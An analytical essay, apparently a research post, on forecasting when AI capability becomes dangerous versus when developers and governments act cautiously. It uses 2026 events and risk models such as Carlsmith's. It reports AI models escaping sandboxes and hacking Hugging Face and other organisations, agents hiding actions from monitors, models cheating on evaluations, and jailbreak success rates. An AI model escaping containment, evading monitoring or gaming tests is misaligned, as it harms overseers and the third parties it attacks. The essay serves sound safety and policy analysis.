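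The lines differ by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings of training compute. If compute tripled each year, as in Anthropic's example, the largest models would take about two years to go from one line to the other. But the difference is weak evidence about D, because both lines bring extra scrutiny or duties, and a government might choose a lower one simply to examine more models.

A fixed number of operations also corresponds to a higher capability every year. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, as in the same example, then after about two years a model trained with 10²⁵ operations will be as capable as one that originally needed 10²⁶. A model at the European threshold would then be as capable as one at the American threshold was when that threshold was set.

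OpenAI has proposed a different scale for shared capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. Even if every developer adopted the scale, someone would still have to find the perplexity at which danger begins.

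### What do experts agree on?

Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in September and October 2024 about how institutions should design thresholds. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The survey had no question about the capability at which danger begins, so its results can't provide a value for σD.

Respondents broadly agreed that different capabilities need different thresholds, with an average rating of 1.06. They disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. They were much closer to agreeing that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

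Respondents' reasons for caution matter more for the danger threshold. They agreed that capability thresholds are hard to set because model evaluations are limited (average 1.21) and because there is a lack of agreed accounts of how AI would cause harm (1.06). Respondents outside the private sector worried considerably more about evaluations than those within it (1.46 versus 0.67). If company staff are right to be less worried, official levels deserve more trust than outsiders give them. But respondents strongly agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold.

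The survey predates the biology trial and every 2026 verdict on Astra and Anthropic's models. Its response rate was 44 per cent, and Schuett and colleagues note that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

### Defences, access and the number of users

Even a perfect measurement of today's danger threshold would go out of date. Suppose danger begins when attackers can expect one catastrophic success per decade. If publishing a model lets ten times as many people use it without safeguards, and the number of attempts also rises tenfold, danger begins when each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed. If every doubling of the task horizon doubles the chance of success, the threshold falls by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months of growth. Better defences that stopped half of all attempts would raise the threshold by one doubling.

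The number of users matters most when an attacker's chance of success rises slowly with capability. If each doubling of the horizon raises that chance by only 40 per cent, a tenfold increase in attempts lowers the threshold by almost seven doublings. The trial's modest result is therefore less reassuring for a model that millions of people can use than for one that a few hundred can. In its 2025 policy notes, Anthropic similarly assumed that the main danger at its first weapons level came from large numbers of people with access to unguarded models. It thought they were more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, than through theft of the model.

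The risk of losing control depends on the access that people give to AI. Anthropic has a separate threshold for systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. A company could move a model past this threshold without retraining it, by letting it run its successor's safety tests.

### Should each risk have its own threshold?

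One argument for separate thresholds is that the evidence differs so much between risks. OpenAI found that Astra could attack hardened software, while the biology trial found only modest help with laboratory work. Safeguards differ too, since a filter for questions about biological viruses won't stop an AI agent from breaking out of its test environment.

Averaging the thresholds of several risks into one also makes danger look further away than it is, because the first danger to arrive can be enough to cause a catastrophe. If three risks have the same estimated threshold, each with an independent error of 1.5 doublings, the lowest true threshold is on average 1.3 doublings below the estimate. At one doubling every four months, danger would begin about five months earlier than estimated.

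The main objection to separate thresholds is that the risks are connected, so each danger may look manageable on its own when the combination is not. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong cyber skills that can also act alone for long periods might get round its sandbox and monitoring. The company could then be unable to track any other risk. Faster AI research could also lead models to reach the biology and cyberattack thresholds sooner.

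More thresholds also mean more definitions to dispute and more tests to run. Anthropic observed in 2025 that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, and it dropped a commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. But even a single risk may need more than one threshold. A student with a chatbot poses a different biological danger from a well-funded team of PhDs, and Anthropic and OpenAI each have two levels to cover them.

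Estimating a separate danger threshold for each risk seems worth the extra work in a forecast, because a single average doesn't show where the earliest danger begins. Forecasters can still account for connections between risks by correlating the errors in their threshold estimates.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

A repeat of the biology trial would help most if it included both an older and a newer model. The difference between them would show how quickly help grows with capability, which was a guess in the calculation above. But the trial would need to be much larger. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, it would need roughly 440 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. An easier option is to count how many steps participants complete, since this showed signs of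 a benefit that the completion rates did not.

For cyberattacks, evaluators could choose a varied sample of critical systems in advance and report the share that a model compromises without human help. This would put a number on "many" and show whether success against a browser carries over to other systems, such as the controls of a power station. Evaluators would have to repeat the test as defenders fixed the flaws, because those fixes would move the threshold and make earlier results out of date.

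For AI research, the most useful evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its full risk report if the company concludes that a model crosses the AI R&D threshold and heavily redacts the public version. The trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review sooner. If outsiders saw the same data at regular intervals before any crossing, they could estimate how fast research was accelerating and how much of that was due to AI. The company would then no longer be the first to judge whether it had reached its own threshold.

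## At what capability level does caution start in practice?

Developers have adopted some kinds of caution at much lower capability levels than others. Anthropic put strong filters against weapons advice on a model whose task horizon was probably a few hours. OpenAI first paused training its best models in the summer of 2026, when horizons had reached at least 11 hours and possibly far more. Governments have mostly asked companies for plans and reports. The capability level at which caution starts therefore depends on which of these measures a forecaster counts as serious caution.

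### Acting because nobody can rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They included classifiers that block dangerous answers as the model writes them, and security measures against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but could no longer rule it out because the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on tests related to weapons.

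Anthropic had started preparing before that doubt arose. When it released the earlier model, it expected a later one to approach the threshold soon and wanted time to improve the safeguards before they were needed. Most of the response lag had therefore passed by the time Claude Opus 4 was ready, and the safeguards were in force on the day of its release.

The safeguards were also narrow. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and testers had found a few jailbreaks that might work, though Anthropic then found ways to fix them. In the same month, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to cover, which it called a minor revision. The company also reserved the right to switch the safeguards off if Claude Opus 4 turned out not to need them. But in February 2026 it committed to maintaining or improving them, so this caution has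 lasted much longer than any pause in training.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it gave ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, a precautionary High rating in biology. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. About six months later, or 1.5 doublings at one every four months, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after several days of tests. Confirming it took another 25 days, and OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards in the meantime.

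A company that acts as soon as it cannot rule out danger will act earlier when its tests are worse. Suppose its estimate of how far a model is from a threshold has a standard deviation of one doubling, and it acts once there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has crossed. It will then act when its best estimate is 1.3 doublings below the threshold. If the standard deviation is two doublings, it will act at 2.6 doublings below. Uncertainty makes a company more cautious under this rule, the opposite of its effect in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. However, a company may become less willing to follow the rule when the cost of acting is high and its rivals do not share it.

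### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI R&D threshold was becoming harder to rule out. Its policy required a written case for any model past that threshold, covering the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and what the company had done about them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Doubt had again led to early action, although a report restrains a model much less than a classifier does.

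Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its pledge to pause. It had committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that if one company stopped while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

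In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development of models that reach the AI R&D threshold in two cases. The first is when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

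A clear lead may be rare. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic has a clear lead when it reaches the threshold, and a further 20 per cent chance that all its close rivals are well guarded. The promises then don't cover the other 60 per cent of cases. In the earlier example, the headline probability was 2.9 per cent when institutions were certain to act. It would rise to about 25 per cent if no caution ever came in the uncovered cases, or to about 14 per cent if Anthropic chose to act anyway in half of them.

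In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Outsiders are left to guess when it will, and they have the same problem with other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 companies it assessed use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development. Several companies measure their risk against their competitors' risk, which could let them all lower their standards together.

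### What stopped after the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

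OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The table lists these measures and those that OpenAI and Anthropic took later in the year.

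| Company and month | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Some resumed fairly quickly, others case by case |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, summer | Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
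| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, by November | General release of new frontier models | No end date announced |

The attack was probably not the only cause of the summer pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". By then OpenAI also had doubts about Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required it to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were ready.

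Whether the framework or the attack caused the pause matters for a forecast. If it was the framework, OpenAI acted at a capability level it had chosen in advance and may do so again. If it was the attack, the timing depended on an accident, and a model that stayed inside its test environment might have become much more capable before anyone slowed down. The two events came within weeks of each other, so we can't tell from their dates which mattered more.

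Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The delay was long enough for models that had already shown they could escape to attack another company, even though four weeks would be less than a quarter of a doubling, which looks negligible beside the uncertainty about the danger threshold.

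OpenAI kept some restrictions after the pause. Before the attack, it had monitored the runs it thought most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and of every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is a capability trigger, but if models of similar scale have similar abilities, OpenAI set it at about the level of the model that had already carried out the attack.

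The released model's safeguards also improved, but they are still only partial. In tests with jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection that can catch what the model fails to refuse.

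### A second escape in September

OpenAI paused again in September, 23 days after restarting its largest run, because a configuration error had let a research model get online. This time it stopped internal use of its frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, according to The Tribune.

During the pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI's work in August had left serious gaps. The company barred internet access before it resumed training, and said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

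Outsiders had less reason to be confident. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

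On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model, and the company wanted to weigh its capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Unlike an 11-day pause, the halt had no end date, and OpenAI gave up the income from a new model. Halting the rollout reduces misuse by customers, but the danger of a model escaping during internal work depends on what OpenAI does with it before release.

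### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. This is the longest delay with a stated minimum so far. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's warning that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one.

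Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Much work therefore seems to have remained 18 months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, although most of the flaws may have been minor.

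If task horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, and growth in task horizons has sped up equally, six weeks is about two-thirds of a doubling. For a forecaster with an expected margin near zero and a spread of 2.1 doublings, adding a third of a doubling to the margin lowers the headline probability by about 2.4 percentage points. Achieving that reduction would require every developer near the danger threshold to stop for six weeks and use the time to prepare, because one company's delay does not change the margin of a rival that continues.

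Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the gap to competition and investors' demands. If a developer produced a new model every six months and research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. The true effect would be smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model.

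Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company joined the stock market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, links the rise to the news and notes that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a six-month delay, particularly if a competitor used that time to take Anthropic's customers.

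### Do incidents make people act?

Some people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to make society careful but not itself catastrophic. Such an accident would help keep the trigger below the danger threshold. Elmore (2025), who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that such accidents are not enough by themselves. Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

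She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. Hospitals blame power cuts or faulty updates, and some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the next such event alarms people less because they have already heard of one.

A comment under Elmore's post quotes a related argument by the writer Gwern that, after a near miss, people can conclude either that disaster came close or that the danger was exaggerated because nothing terrible happened. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a series of earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore. Another commenter is more hopeful, citing political science research on how shocks make new policy possible. ChatGPT's launch was such a shock, although in the commenter's view little of the resulting policymaking lasted.

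The events of 2026 fit Elmore's conditions better inside the companies than outside. Security engineers know what a sandbox escape means and how to respond to one. Even so, OpenAI overlooked signs for weeks, as one would expect from Gwern's argument. The public has found the incidents harder to follow. KTVU reports that the research group Transluce could not confidently attribute attempts to hack a Canadian government website to OpenAI's agents, although the tactics were similar.

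Public warnings can also arrive late. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its cyber skills, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. At four months per doubling, the frontier advanced by about one doubling between the break-ins and the disclosure. Anthropic did not find out that Claude had hacked three organisations until its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs. Any trigger that depends on incidents has to allow for the time it takes to discover and disclose them.

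People could also reasonably disagree about what the Hugging Face attack meant. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. One reader may see a badly configured experiment that engineers have since fixed. Another may notice that developers need to run models with reduced safeguards to test them, so similar conditions will recur with more capable models.

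The companies' responses were also specific to the kind of incident. OpenAI isolated its networks, extended its monitoring and trained its models to respect restrictions. These measures address escapes and cyberattacks, but would do little to stop a customer from getting help with a biological weapon. A forecaster who expects incidents to lower the capability level at which caution starts should therefore expect this only for the kind of risk that produced them. Biological misuse might cause no minor incidents before a major attack.

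Governments could also act without any disaster. Politicians might come to see AI as a threat to their own lives and power, as they did with nuclear weapons. The trigger would then depend on what leaders believe, which can change much faster than AI capability.

### What sets off government rules?

Most government rules so far depend on a developer's size or on how it trains and uses a model. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose AI start at 10²⁵ training operations, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

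Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, a company must define tiers of risk according to what its models can do (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). At least one tier must lie beyond current models, and the company has to estimate when its models will reach it. That could shorten the response lag, since authorities can start to prepare before a model reaches the tier. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

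California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds and safeguards. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

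SB 53 can make a company's own trigger binding, but the company still chooses the trigger and can reduce its legal obligations by weakening its framework. Breaking the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, so the fine alone is unlikely to make a company of that size delay a model.

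Chinese rules instead require providers to register a public AI service and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly concern content and security rather than catastrophe. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published a voluntary framework that is closer to a caution trigger. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can lead to limits on development or release.

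The incidents of summer 2026 have prompted only mild political action in the United States so far. Rep. Lieu's office has described a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which will have no legal force unless Congress passes it. In September, several leading companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, committing to "self-police" their models, as Scripps News puts it. The accord applies to the companies that signed it, regardless of what their models can do, and there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

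In November Amodei asked for more than this. He wants the law to require testing by the government or organisations it licenses, and to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would be a trigger in the full sense, and it would remove, at least among American companies, the competitive problem that led Anthropic to drop its own pledge. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long delay under American law alone could still end their lead.

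Laws also take time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and California did not pass SB 53 until September 2025. The law took effect just over three years after ChatGPT's launch, long enough for task horizons to double about 8.6 times at METR's growth rate since 2023. Counting from the launch overstates the response lag if California only decided to act later, but SB 53 is also a fairly light law. A government that waited for a clear danger signal before drafting a stricter one would need either much faster legislation or a very wide gap between the capability level that triggers caution and the level that is dangerous.

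### Where was the trigger on the task horizon?

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which was released between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Based on METR's January figures for those two models, the safeguards probably began at a time horizon between one hour and just over five hours.

The first pause in training is much harder to place. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model closest to the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The model often cheated, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR's estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The two figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress if each doubling takes four months.

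The lower figure is a better guide to how much useful work the model can do. The higher one is far above METR's 16-hour limit, so it mostly shows that the model was too capable for the test to measure reliably. But treating every cheat as a failure could hide part of the danger. A model that cheats by breaking into the surrounding computer system has failed at the task, but it has shown a skill that matters for loss of control. Other cheats, such as altering a badly protected test file, may need very little skill.

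Suppose danger begins at a true horizon of 160 hours, as in the earlier example, the spread is 2.1 doublings, and the pause had brought full and lasting caution at once. If the pause came at a horizon of 11.3 hours, the net margin would be +3.8 doublings and the headline probability about 3 per cent. If it came at 270 hours, the margin would be about −0.8 doublings and the probability about 26 per cent. Both results describe the same pause, and they differ only because of how METR scores cheating. A forecaster who gave them equal weight would report about 15 per cent.

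Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by measuring the distance to danger in doublings from a known model instead of in hours. Someone who believes danger begins two doublings beyond Sol does not need to know Sol's horizon to calculate the margin, but they still need a reason to choose two doublings rather than five.

### Has serious caution begun?

On one reading, caution has begun before catastrophe. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 before it knew it had to, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra while its Critical rating was still in doubt. The measures have also become stronger. In 2025 developers added filters to products and then released them, but in 2026 they stopped training runs and held back models. Anthropic's November delay is particularly good evidence for this reading because no accident of its own had forced the company to act.

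A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that an institution set its caution trigger low enough. Models might already be past the danger threshold for some risk without anyone having used them to cause a disaster, either because safeguards worked or because nobody capable has tried.

On the other reading, the caution has been partial, reversible and dependent on competitors. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of a doubling time, and a model escaped again soon after the first pause. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge before any of the 2026 pauses, and it chose a waiting period far shorter than the one its chief executive recommends. The developers also paused at different times, so the industry never stopped all at once. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, the margin still depends on the developer that is slowest to respond.

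The second reading fits the record better if "serious caution" means enough to prevent a catastrophe. Developers have spent money and lost time, but they have not yet shown that they will do so for many months while a rival catches up. If Anthropic decides in January to extend its delay because its safety work is behind schedule, and a competitor releases a better model in the meantime, that would be much stronger evidence of serious caution than a six-week delay planned in advance. Restarting on time would be harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot easily judge whether the safety work has gone well.

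A forecaster can still count the existing safeguards as reducing risk without treating them as full caution. Suppose the expected margin for full caution is zero, and that r and q are 2 and 40 per cent as before. If the forecaster ignores the existing safeguards, the headline probability is 21 per cent. If those safeguards would halve the risk in cases where full caution comes too late, q falls to 20 per cent and the headline probability to 11 per cent. A forecaster who decided that the events of 2026 already amounted to full and lasting caution would report only 2 per cent.

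## What do published AI risk models assume about the two levels?

Forecasters can disagree widely about how much caution is already in force, so readers of a published risk model need to know what it assumes about this, but the assumption is rarely explicit. Some models include people's response in a single conditional probability. Others link danger to a milestone, or represent danger as a curve and caution as beginning on a particular date.

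### A chain of premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI estimates the chance of catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that must all happen. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, lists the steps. People must be able to build highly capable AI and have strong incentives to use it. Safe versions must be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Some of the systems in use must then seek power in harmful ways, and their power must grow until they disempower nearly all of humanity. That outcome must also amount to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's numbers gave about 5 per cent. He later raised the estimate to about 10 per cent, but *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports finding no record of which steps he had changed.

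No step in the chain specifies the capability level at which institutions act. The danger threshold is part of the definition of the AI that starts the chain, so forecasters can express doubt about when such AI will arrive but not about how capable it must be. Caution could affect several steps, because a careful society might test a system for longer or never deploy it. It matters most in the step about growing power, where forecasters have to guess whether people will notice and correct a misbehaving AI. A high estimate there could mean that people will try to correct it too late, or that they will try in time and fail.

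In the essay's survey, 42 people answered six questions about a version of this chain that assumes such AI is invented, has no deadline, and excludes catastrophes that someone deliberately tells an AI to cause. On average, respondents gave a 57 per cent chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. The 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave an average of 76 per cent. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gives an overall probability of 18.7 per cent for the whole group and 29.6 per cent for those 14.

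*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* attributes almost all of that difference to the question about correction, but its own averages suggest that the question accounts for just over half. Replacing the group's 57 per cent with the experts' 76 per cent raises the result from 18.7 to 24.9 per cent, about six points of the 11-point difference.

The other five steps multiply to about 33 per cent, so the headline probability is that figure times the chance that correction fails. The answers also imply a net margin if correction fails only when it comes too late and the spread is 2.1 doublings, as in earlier examples. The average net margin is then −0.4 doublings for the group and −1.5 for the experts, a difference of four to five months at one doubling every four months. The survey asked when such AI would be invented, but not when correction would come, so respondents may have had other reasons for their answers.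 But a disagreement that seems to be about the nature of AI could equally be about whether institutions act a few months earlier or later.

### Replacing each number with a distribution

The essay's main purpose is to show how taking uncertainty about each step seriously affects a forecast. It applies a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used to study why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times.

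Low answers have a disproportionate effect on the results. Four answers of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent multiply to about 1.3 per cent, and a sixth answer cannot raise the product, even if it is 100 per cent. About half of the simulated results were below 3 per cent, while around one in 20 was 50 per cent or more. Their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n results, was 1.6 per cent. Very small results lower this kind of mean sharply.

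The essay's best estimate is 1.6 per cent, nearly ten times lower than most experts' figures, but the lower number comes from the choice of average. When the draws are independent, the ordinary mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the ordinary mean should stay near 18.7 per cent however widely the answers vary. It is also the right average for estimating the chance of catastrophe. If a forecaster thinks risks of 2 and 40 per cent are equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is 21 per cent, although the geometric mean is only 8.9 per cent.

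The distribution is more useful than the 1.6 per cent, as the author says. It suggests that the world is probably fairly safe but may be very dangerous. The net margin implies the same when a forecaster doesn't know whether caution will be late. The author recommends spending much more on finding out which of these worlds we live in, and ranks the question about correction among the two most informative. Of the two, it is the more useful for judging the risk from AI that escapes human control.

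The essay's author concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, the first highly capable AI might be a simulation of a human brain, which could both arrive sooner and be easier to align with human values, and drawing the parameters independently would leave out that connection.

To see what correlation changes, suppose there are only two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 20 or 80 per cent.

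| Relation between the steps | Possible products | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| High values occur together | 4% or 64% | 34% | 16% |
| Unrelated | 4%, 16%, 16% or 64% | 25% | 16% |
| One is high when the other is low | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The geometric mean is the same in every row, so correlation alone would not change the essay's 1.6 per cent. It would change the ordinary mean and the share of low-risk worlds, which matter more. When respondents estimated the chance of catastrophe directly, their average answer was 23.2 per cent instead of 18.7. Positive correlation could explain that gap, since someone pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others, but respondents' answers may also have been inconsistent.

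The correlation between caution and danger could go either way. Fast progress would leave less time both to make AI safe and to correct it. But AI that is hard to make safe might cause more accidents early on, and so alarm people sooner. Random draws also combine one person's answer about correction with another person's idea of the AI that needs correcting. A respondent who imagined a clumsy system might have answered very differently about a subtle one.

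### Conditioning on a warning incident

The chain also assumes that only one dangerous AI is ever built. The author notes that containing one AI would not guarantee containing the next, so the model may badly misrepresent a world with many. Containing the first would also give people a warning, and a forecaster could ask how that would change their behaviour.

Suppose such a warning has a 50 per cent chance of occurring, and correction fails in 60 per cent of cases after a warning but 92 per cent without one. These invented figures average to the experts' 76 per cent. If the experts' other answers stay the same, the headline probability is about 23 per cent after a warning and 36 per cent without one. The 76 per cent average does not show how much the forecast depends on people reacting to an incident.

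A warning is also evidence about the AI. If it led the same experts to raise the chance that alignment is hard from 76 to 90 per cent, the probability after a warning would rise from 23 to 28 per cent, almost back to the original 30. The Hugging Face attack gave forecasters evidence about both the AI and people's reactions, because OpenAI's models broke out of a test and OpenAI then paused some of its training. Two forecasters could therefore agree that the attack was a serious warning but revise their estimates in opposite directions. To interpret those revisions, a reader would need each forecaster's estimates of how people react to an incident and of what it reveals about AI.

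### Danger at a milestone

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, place the danger threshold at the arrival of transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect such AI to take over society's main decisions, partly because firms that keep slower human decision-makers would lose to competitors that don't. After that, people can no longer interfere, so the AI's goals must be compatible with human flourishing on the first critical attempt.

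As in the model with a known danger threshold, caution that begins after the takeover has no benefit, however short the delay. Extinction may come much later, for example when the AI acquires a new capability, but the last chance to prevent it is before the takeover. A government that waited for visible harm could therefore act too late even if the harm developed slowly.

Growiec and Prettner list forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI that range from 2027 to 2047. This 20-year range doesn't measure uncertainty about the danger threshold, because forecasters may agree on the threshold but disagree about how fast AI is approaching it, or they may define transformative AI differently.

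In their analysis, a benevolent planner acting for all humanity decides how cautious to be. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if some risk remained. If the benefits of abundance could grow without limit, the planner might accept the risk but would still pay a lot to reduce it. This planner doesn't have to watch rivals or persuade a legislature, so the analysis shows how much caution would be worth but not whether real institutions would act in time.

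### What happens when a pause starts later?

Gan's paper on risk ceilings contains a danger curve and a date for caution. Its 18-month scenario measures capability on an index from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The paper assumes that safety research reduces the danger from models in use and from each advance to a stronger model, and that early findings continue to protect later models.

A pause therefore has a benefit and a cost. Researchers learn more before development resumes, but the current model stays in use meanwhile. Gan gives the net value of a short pause, per month, as:

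net value = mA − w

Here m is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for a month. A and w are measured in cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). At the start, A is 1.386, or a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. With m at 0.086, a month of research removes 0.119 from the later hazard, while waiting that month adds only 0.002. Over time, A shrinks and w rises because the model in use is more dangerous. The net value of waiting another month, mA − w, reaches zero at month 15.9.

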